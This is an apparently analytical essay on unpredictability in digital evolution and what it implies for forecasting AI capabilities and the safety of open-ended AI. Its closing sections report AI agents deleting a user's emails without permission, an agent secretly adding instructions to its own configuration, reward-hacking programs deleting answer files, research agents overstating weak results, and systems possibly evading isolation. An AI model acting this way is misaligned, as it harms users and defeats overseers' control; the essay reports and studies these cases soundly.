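Researchers could have anticipated some of the surprises in digital evolution with better tests. Sampling random code, for instance, would have shown roughly how often self-copying programs occur. But some theorists argue that open-ended evolution must produce things that no test could anticipate. They use "unpredictable" in several senses, and at least four different claims about a new ability go by that name:

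- *Unforeseen*: nobody happened to predict it.
- *No shortcut*: the only way to find out whether it will appear is to run the system, or an exact copy, step by step.
- *Undecidable*: no single algorithm gives the right answer for every system of that kind.
- *No odds*: nobody can predict it even statistically, for example by estimating how often it appears in repeated runs.

The researchers did not foresee box riding in hide-and-seek, but that is a fact about what they expected. Other claims of unpredictability are about the system itself, and one can be true while another is false. For example, nobody knows how to tell which Avida population will evolve the logic function EQU without running it, yet 46% of populations evolved it when all nine functions were rewarded.

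### Weak emergence in a grid of cells

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) turned the "no shortcut" claim into a definition. A property of a whole system is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulating every step. Even a being that could calculate perfectly at any speed would have to go through the same steps.

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau tests the idea on cellular automata, grids of living and dead cells that all update at once. In "Spreading Life", a dead cell comes alive if any of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell therefore grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps. After 1,000 steps, the square contains 2,001<sup>2</sup>, or 4,004,001, living cells. Since a formula gives the square's size, that size is not weakly emergent.

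The Game of Life has a slightly more complicated rule. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and sends smaller patterns gliding across the grid. It settles down after 1,103 steps, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it.

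Bedau admits he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible here. If a shortcut exists, the outcome is not weakly emergent, even if nobody finds it. Most claims of weak emergence are therefore conjectures, supported by the fact that nobody has found a quicker method than simulation.

Weak emergence is also a very broad category. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes a narrower definition that excludes large-scale behaviour that is merely random. Under either definition, a weakly emergent ability need not surprise anyone who can run a copy of the system first.

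The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process with no shortcut *computationally irreducible*. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates the opposite case with bacteria that divide once per generation. Over 20 generations, adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 1,048,575 additions, while doubling the total each generation takes only 20 steps.

### From the halting problem to evolution

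The "undecidable" claim rests on the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. The core of the argument is short:

1. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer.
2. Write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts.
3. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

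Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) extend this to adaptation in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*. For any program T, they construct an artificial world in which an organism stays badly adapted while T runs and becomes well adapted once T stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such organisms will become adapted would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

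The Game of Life has the same limit. Its patterns can form a working computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. Many cases are still easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells, for example, never changes.

### Does open-endedness require undecidability?

The construction shows that adaptation *can* be undecidable. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues go further and argue that it must be undecidable in any system that is open-ended in a strong sense. Their argument has five steps:

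1. An evolving system follows a fixed, computable rule without chance. It never repeats, so it has infinitely many possible states.
2. A state is adapted if a short program can work out the environment from it. An organism that has to find food is adapted if a few simple rules, applied to its genome, give the food's location.
3. In a strongly open-ended system, adapted states keep reaching new levels of complexity and never fall back far. Complexity here means structure, so both random and very regular states score low.
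4. Suppose an algorithm could list the times at which the system is adapted. The system's rule, this algorithm and the number 1,000,000 would then be enough to reconstruct the millionth adapted state. The rule and the algorithm contribute a fixed amount of structure, however far down the list one goes. Some of the numbers have no pattern, so they contribute almost none.
5. The complexity of adapted states would therefore keep falling back to a low level, which contradicts step 3. So no such algorithm exists.

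They add that no algorithm can identify more than a finite number of the adapted states.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also consider a weaker definition, which only requires complexity to keep reaching new highs. By some measures of complexity, a perfectly predictable program that prints every possible string in order meets this definition, so they strengthened it to exclude such trivial cases. Undecidability therefore follows from one demanding kind of open-endedness, not from endless novelty in general.

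It is also unclear whether any computer program could meet the stronger definition. The paper's only example is a system that searches for the programs that run longest before stopping. Its rule requires solving the halting problem, so no computer can run it.

There may be no computable example if the definition has to cover every adapted state. If the environment is also computable, an observer could try every sufficiently short program on every state, with increasing time limits, and eventually recognise each adapted state. This search is an algorithm that lists adapted states, so by steps 4 and 5 their complexity would keep falling back. The theorem could then apply only to a selection of the adapted states, such as the most complex ones.

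Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability*, proves a related result about whether a theory could determine, for every possible state of an evolving population, whether that state will ever occur. Such a theory would have to determine, for example, whether the 1918 influenza pandemic will return. For open-ended evolution, this is possible only if evolution is "progressive", meaning that someone can number the states so that the numbers only go up over time. If the total length of all genomes rose every generation, for instance, the theory could rule out a state with a total of 5,000 instructions once the population passed that length without reaching that state.

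### What a real computer changes

Real computers break several of the assumptions behind these theorems:

- *Unlimited memory.* A closed, deterministic computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and running it until then always gives the answer.
- *Unlimited time.* The theorems concern whether something will *ever* happen. To learn whether it will happen in the next million steps, a forecaster can run a copy for a million steps.
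- *A perfect answer in every case.* The theorems don't rule out a method that is right 95% of the time, or one that sometimes gives no answer.

With finite memory, the question is decidable in theory, but answering it is rarely practical because the system usually takes far too long to repeat a state. Forecasters usually want a good estimate for a limited period, so the other two points matter more to them.

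### Random Boolean networks

In December 2025, López-Díaz and colleagues reported simulations of mechanisms they call "undecidability-adjacent". They used random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and its next state depends on a few randomly chosen nodes. Biologists use these networks as simple models of how genes regulate one another. An ordinary random Boolean network is deterministic and always ends up in a repeating loop of states.

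The researchers compared ordinary networks with five alternatives:

- *Context switching*: the network occasionally changes from one complete set of rules to another.
- *Modal rules*: some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of a further group of nodes are on.
- *Contradictory rules*: some outputs conflict, and the majority of incoming signals decides.
- *Quantum-inspired rules*: a coin toss settles some outputs, and some nodes copy a distant partner.
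- *Rule mutation*: outputs flip at random whenever the network reads them.

They generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, from 1.1 to 4.5 inputs per node on average, and ran each for a million steps. Their score was

Ω = (1/T<sup>2</sup>) Σ d<sub>j</sub>k<sub>j</sub>

where T is the number of steps, k<sub>j</sub> is the length of a loop and d<sub>j</sub> is the time the network spends in it. A network that spends 1,000 steps in a loop of 10 states scores 1,000 × 10/1,000<sup>2</sup> = 0.01. After a million steps in the same loop, it scores only 0.00001. A network that never returns to an earlier state scores zero. High scores over long runs therefore go to networks that keep finding new, long-lasting loops.

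When all nodes updated together, context switching scored highest in networks with low to medium connectivity, and modal rules in densely connected ones. With more uneven wiring and random update times, the score for context switching fell almost to zero. Modal rules still did best at high connectivity, while contradictory and quantum-inspired rules did better in sparser networks. Ordinary networks and rule mutation scored poorly throughout.

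These results don't test the theorem. López-Díaz and colleagues did not prove that anything in their networks is undecidable, and they point out that Ω must eventually fall to zero in any network with a fixed number of states. The alternatives also introduced chance, which ordinary networks lack. Chance alone can't explain the high scores, since rule mutation is random too. The simulations suggest that some structured kinds of variation delay repetition, and that the best kind depends on the network's wiring and timing.

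### Unpredictability by definition

Some definitions of open-endedness include unpredictability. Hughes and colleagues, for example, require that an open-ended system always eventually produce something harder for the observer to predict. If novelty means that an observer fails to predict something, then the unpredictability of open-ended systems to that observer follows from the definition and is not a discovery.

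To test whether open-ended systems are unpredictable, researchers would have to identify open-endedness by something other than unpredictability, such as a count of new capabilities, and then measure how well forecasters did. Some systems might turn out to be both open-ended and fairly predictable. Hughes and colleagues' definition allows this, because it also requires that the observer's predictions improve with experience.

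Hernández-Orozco and colleagues avoid this circularity because their measures of complexity don't depend on anyone's surprise. But those measures give a low score to anything a short program can generate from a patternless number, so they already come close to excluding predictable systems.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

A perfect simulation of a cellular automaton gives the state of every cell, but it doesn't identify organisms or abilities, so a forecaster could run one and still miss a new ability. *Computational Complexity of Observing Evolution in Artificial-Life Forms* (Misra, 2018) therefore treats observation as a separate computation with its own computational requirements. Misra writes that there is generally no known way to decide what kinds of lifelike entities might emerge without watching a simulation closely.

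Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Physicists can describe all the possible states of a system before they calculate what it will do. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists cannot, because evolution keeps finding new uses for existing parts and no algorithm can list all the possible uses of a part. Without such a list, they say, nobody can write equations for how life will evolve. They also argue that history matters because life can try only a tiny share of the possibilities. The universe could not produce every protein of 200 amino acids even in 10<sup>39</sup> times its lifetime.

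The argument applies only partly to digital evolution, where researchers can specify every possible genome in advance. It is more plausible for the abilities those genomes might produce. But even if nobody can list all those abilities, it doesn't follow that nobody can estimate their odds. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes, so some outcomes are evidently more likely than others. A forecaster can also estimate how often runs produce something unexpected without knowing what it will be.

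### What the theorems leave open

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that computational irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover every case, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. Scientific predictions never meet these standards. A weather forecast, for example, can be useful without being certain or covering the whole of next year.

Researchers can often predict outcomes statistically even when predicting them exactly requires a simulation. Most random starting patterns in the Game of Life quickly produce a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Researchers can run many random patterns, measure how often a glider appears, and use that frequency to estimate how likely a new pattern is to produce one.

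Bedau also describes two variants of the game whose overall behaviour is easier to predict. If cells need exactly three living neighbours both to come alive and to survive, every pattern soon shrinks to a few fixed or blinking shapes. If they need exactly two, almost every pattern spreads in a chaotic mass. In both variants, finding the exact arrangement of cells still requires running the simulation. Bedau stresses that people learned these regularities by watching earlier runs, so such predictions are hardest to make for the first system of its kind.

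Predictions can also become easier when they leave out detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that described how the blocks changed. They found a rule for the blocks in 240 of the 256 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, though the blocks were not always easier to predict than the original cells.

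One of the successes was rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. The researchers divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps, a black block stays black only if both of its neighbours are black too. This is enough to predict, without simulating the individual cells, that a row of nine black blocks with no black block next to it will shrink to seven blocks, then five, three and one, and disappear after 15 steps.

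The simpler description may leave out whatever the forecaster cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a perfectly predictable description even of Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, but it captures only the fact that one particular sequence of five cells never appears after the start. The bacterial fitness curve was far more informative, but it also did not indicate that the bacteria would grow on citrate.

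## What the experiments imply for forecasting AI

Forecasters can draw two inferences about AI from digital evolution, one about plateaus and one about surprises. Both depend on a fairly secure claim about digital evolution and a much less secure claim that AI loops resemble it.

### From past plateaus to future plateaus

The argument for a plateau has two premises:

1. Almost every system of digital evolution that researchers have measured has stopped producing new kinds of capability.
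2. Whatever stopped those systems is also present in AI training loops and self-improvement loops.
3. AI loops will therefore probably stop producing new kinds of capability too.

The first premise is mostly true, but researchers judged the plateaus by measures they had chosen in advance and in runs of limited length. Some Avida populations later passed their predicted ceilings, and Enhanced POET was still solving new courses when its runs ended.

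The second premise is harder to defend, because AI loops differ from digital evolution in at least five ways. One is how they learn. A mutation changes a program at random, while gradient learning calculates which way to adjust every weight in a network at once. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change typically affects performance about 40,000 times less than a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it makes performance worse. But a gradient only shows how to improve the current score. The walkers that learned to stop in front of obstacles, instead of crossing them, had followed their reward to a point where they could no longer improve. Gradient learning therefore makes improvement faster but doesn't guarantee that it will go further. Loops in which an agent edits its own code don't use gradients for those edits.

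Such loops rely on another difference. Language models start with a great deal of human knowledge, while Avida's ancestor could only copy itself. Cao and Yang object that models inherit their concepts from training data instead of inventing them. They doubt that any current system, if it had never seen any mathematics, would come up with the idea of number by looking at five apples, seven chairs and three people. They may be right, but a system can achieve a lot by recombining the concepts it has. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

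Computing power is a third difference. Most digital evolution ran in a world of fixed size, whereas AI developers keep buying more computers. More resources don't always help much. In Geb, large increases in the system's limits added only a few active genes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback from AI to AI research into three stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The second stage could fail if researchers had plenty of AI labour but too few computers for their experiments. Davidson argues that research is already roughly twice as fast without having hit this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but that the limit could still appear later.

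Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People also intervene in AI development far more than they did in most runs of digital evolution. Nobody added a new resource to Tierra when its programs ran out of opportunities, whereas AI developers regularly replace the tasks, the training method and the model. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which were produced by a change in training. Progress in one training loop can therefore level off while the field keeps improving, because people start a different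 loop.

The argument is fairly strong for a loop that runs alone with a fixed model or a fixed set of tasks, and the six self-training methods that peaked within 15 rounds are direct evidence for it. It is weak as a forecast for AI in general, because that would also require developers to run out of new methods, and digital evolution provides no evidence about whether they will.

### Progress where answers are hard to check

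The fifth difference is that some AI loops have excellent verifiers and others have almost none. Cao and Yang distinguish two problems. Sometimes a test exists but is slow or expensive, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. In other cases no current test can measure an idea's value, because the idea will only help solve problems that nobody can yet state. A loop can't select for improvements it can't detect, so a plateau is more likely in these areas than in mathematics or programming.

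In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

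The logs show why the agents' work fell short. The agents tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A different model with different control software repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the papers.

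Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have since released stronger models, but later tests had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

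In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study of the two papers. These results are good evidence of a gap, but it is less clear whether the gap is growing, since METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and nobody has a common scale for measuring both kinds of progress. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than reach a general plateau. They plan to repeat their open-ended tests with better models, which would show whether the gap is closing.

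### From past surprises to future surprises

The argument about surprises has the same structure:

1. Digital evolution has repeatedly produced behaviour that its designers neither asked for nor expected.
2. AI loops also search a very large space of possibilities and keep whatever scores well.
3. AI loops will therefore produce abilities that nobody foresaw.

The first premise is certainly true, but it is weaker than it sounds. Many of the best-known surprises were exploited flaws or unusual ways to reach a rewarded goal. The clearest unplanned capability, counting steps, evolved in one of 50 populations and failed on unfamiliar trails.

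AI models differ from artificial life systems in ways that both weaken and strengthen this argument. Pretraining on human writing makes many abilities easier to anticipate, because forecasters can start from a list of what people can do. But it also gives a model so many partial skills that nobody can test all the combinations. More computing power allows more attempts, so rare outcomes turn up more often. Frequent human inspection should catch some surprises early, but only if the inspectors test for them or the behaviour is conspicuous.

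AI loops will therefore very likely produce at least one unforeseen ability. But forecasters usually need to know how many to expect, when they will appear and whether any will be dangerous, and the answers don't follow from this conclusion.

Forecasters can be surprised by when a capability arrives or by which capability arrives. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems that its AI had found. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. Developers had deliberately trained their models in mathematics, so the surprise was in the timing, which the median forecast missed by decades. The most interesting surprises in digital evolution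 were abilities that nobody had thought to list beforehand.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about whether new abilities appear without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

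In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees almost no success and then a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also scored ordinary image-recognition networks more harshly, which made the networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

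Their result shows that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. But users often need the whole answer to be right, and the ability to produce one reliably may still arrive quickly. A smoother measure gives advance warning only if someone chooses it before the jump, so forecasters have to work out early which measure will matter. Even partial credit might not have shown the preparation for the logic function EQU in Avida.

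### How recent forecasts turned out

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters mostly predicted broad measures instead of single abilities. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

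Todd compared forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Others have scored their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the 2025 predictions from *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her forecast of time horizons after only two months.

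| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
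| Lifland and Kokotajlo, pace of measured progress | The pace in *AI 2027* | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% |
| Cotra, time horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | Up to 27 hours by November 2026, on harder tasks |

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the older trend and the faster one, which then continued. Second, Todd had treated equal differences in benchmark scores as equal progress, but on a curve that grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

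Cotra's case shows how noisy the measurements are. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval went from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best measured horizon was close to Cotra's original median. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Cotra may have abandoned a good forecast.

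These records suggest that extending the recent trend in a broad measure worked better than expert intuition. But they cover only a short period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually expected fast progress would have done well. A forecaster who keeps extending the trend could miss a slowdown, as others missed the acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect progress to slow as computing power and research staff grow more slowly, before accounting for any help from AI.

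How far to trust the time horizon itself depends on the use a forecaster makes of it:

- The rate of growth is fairly robust. In ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.
- Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
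- Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside two companies, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison doesn't refute the trend, since models could improve at messy work at a similar rate, starting from a lower level. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would mean the benchmark increasingly overstates what models can do in practice.

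Forecasting AI's capabilities is also different from forecasting their effects. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. The record so far supports this view. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, even though its capabilities grew faster than almost anyone expected.

None of these methods predicts which new ability will appear next, just as the fitness curve of Lenski's bacteria did not indicate that they would evolve to grow on citrate. A forecaster can instead estimate how often a particular ability arises under given conditions. In Avida, that would have meant measuring how rewards for simpler functions changed the chance of evolving EQU. This requires naming the ability first and then running the system more than once.

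### What fifty failures can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a training process 50 times and a dangerous ability never appears. If each run has a chance p of producing it, all 50 runs fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. The largest p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058

A chance of 5.8% per run is therefore still possible, and at that rate about 58 of 1,000 further runs would produce the ability. The same calculation works for other numbers of runs:

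| Runs without the ability | Highest chance per run still possible | Expected cases in 1,000 more runs at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may be zero. They also assume that the test never misses the ability. If it catches only half of all cases, the upper limit after 50 runs with no detections is 11.6%. The limits apply only to runs under the same conditions. The 50 Avida populations rewarded for EQU alone never evolved it, but adding rewards for simpler functions raised the success rate far above 5.8%.

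For AI, it matters a great deal what counts as a run. An evaluator can easily ask one model the same question 3,000 times. The answers provide good evidence about that model, but very little evidence about what would happen if the developer trained another model in the same way, because they all come from a single training run. Developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, so their situation is usually the one in the first row of the table.

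### Getting more warning

Repeated runs are affordable in some settings. The main experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, so ten runs would cost about $220,000, a small amount for a large AI company. For the largest models, developers could repeat only the final stages of training or do the repeated runs on smaller models. However, smaller models may lack the component skills for an ability that a larger model would acquire.

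Replays from saved checkpoints would help most after a developer discovers an unexpected ability, because the developer could restart training from several earlier points and find out when the ability became likely. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that experimenters can begin without detailed records. If a program controls its own random numbers, they can repeat an interesting run exactly and record more the second time. This is much less practical for an AI agent that uses the internet or deals with people, since nobody can make websites and people respond identically again. Developers of such agents would need to save more from the start, including the agent's memory, tools and archive as well as its weights. If agents train against one another, the checkpoint should contain all of them, because an agent restarted without its rivals may develop differently.

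Tests of component skills require fewer resources and can give warning before an ability appears. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found could serve as a checklist for autonomous research. An evaluator could measure separately whether agents abandon a bad approach, judge when evidence is strong enough, use the time they have and keep following instructions. Rapid improvement on all of these would suggest that open-ended research was getting close, even if every finished paper still failed. However, no single simpler function was essential for EQU in the Avida experiments, so a missing component does not prove that the whole ability is out of reach.

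Developers can also track whether a loop is still producing anything new. In the self-training experiments, the novelty of the training data dropped one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. This kind of signal predicts a plateau better than it predicts an unplanned capability. A rise in novelty indicates that something has changed, but someone has to look at what the system is doing to find out what.

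*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends several practices for tests on long, realistic tasks, including publishing the logs, watching the agent in real time and recording every human intervention. In its own trial, an agent built a simple phone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. Without a record of that intervention, the trial would have looked like a fully independent success. Logs also let researchers search for an ability later, when they know what to look for.

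Old test results also need to be updated. In the experiments on permission checks, Zhang and colleagues found that returning to an earlier program was safe only if it passed the current tests. When a rule change made every stored program unsafe, the system had to pause until it had written a correct one.

Written predictions before each run, which would show how often surprises happen in digital evolution, would be a cheap addition for AI developers too.

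### Can open-ended AI be made safe?

Nobody can test all of a system's future abilities for safety beforehand if those abilities can't be listed. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, identified this as a problem specific to open-ended search, where the creativity that makes a system useful also makes it hard to control predictably. They proposed that artificial life researchers help study the problem, since those researchers have experience with such systems.

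Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from a definition of open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn from. An evaluator may estimate that the risk from an open-ended system's current outputs is below an acceptable limit. But the system must eventually produce outputs that are harder to predict, and the risk from some of these may exceed the limit. They conclude that a safety test at one moment can't permanently certify an open-ended system, and that developers should study the risks before deploying such systems widely.

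The recommendation is sensible, but the definition supports it less than it seems to. A program that composed ever stranger music could meet the definition without harming anyone. Novelty makes future harm harder to rule out but doesn't make it likely. The definition also requires that an observer get better at predicting the system by continuing to watch it, which is a reason to expect continuous monitoring to work better than a single test.

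Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for prediction. Digital evolution suggests that a fixed reward is often a poor basis. The simulated creatures that fell over instead of jumping and the programs that deleted their own answer files all had fixed rewards.

Their real-world examples concern OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents act on a user's accounts and files. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These incidents show that constraints can disappear during long tasks, but not that the agents gained new abilities, since they could already delete emails and edit files.

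Sheth and colleagues also claim that developers face a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows fast growth with poor security, but it can't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. A faster and more accurate automatic check could improve both speed and safety without reducing novelty, and the trade-off becomes unavoidable only when developers have already made such improvements.

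Sheth and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. The reply is that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less restricted one, and the spread of cheating among teams of agents shows that agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Others value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can find weaknesses in other models. Sheth and colleagues accept this but say it doesn't make the search itself safe. The third objection is that safety rules will either fail or remove the creativity that makes these systems worth building. They answer that early analysis can preserve the benefits and avoid hasty regulation later, which is reasonable but doesn't show that effective rules exist.

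One proposal is to limit how much each new product may differ from the last, so that people can keep up. This could make review easier, but it would not reliably stop a new ability from appearing suddenly. In most of the Avida populations that evolved EQU, the final step was a single mutation.

Limits on what a system can do in the outside world look more promising, because they don't depend on predicting its next ability. Sheth and colleagues suggest isolated test environments and restrictions on actions with serious consequences. Kapoor and colleagues similarly want society to become more resilient to AI risks, which they consider the most neglected defence. A system may acquire the ability to get around its isolation, so developers would have to keep testing the barriers against each new version, including versions that score no better than the last.
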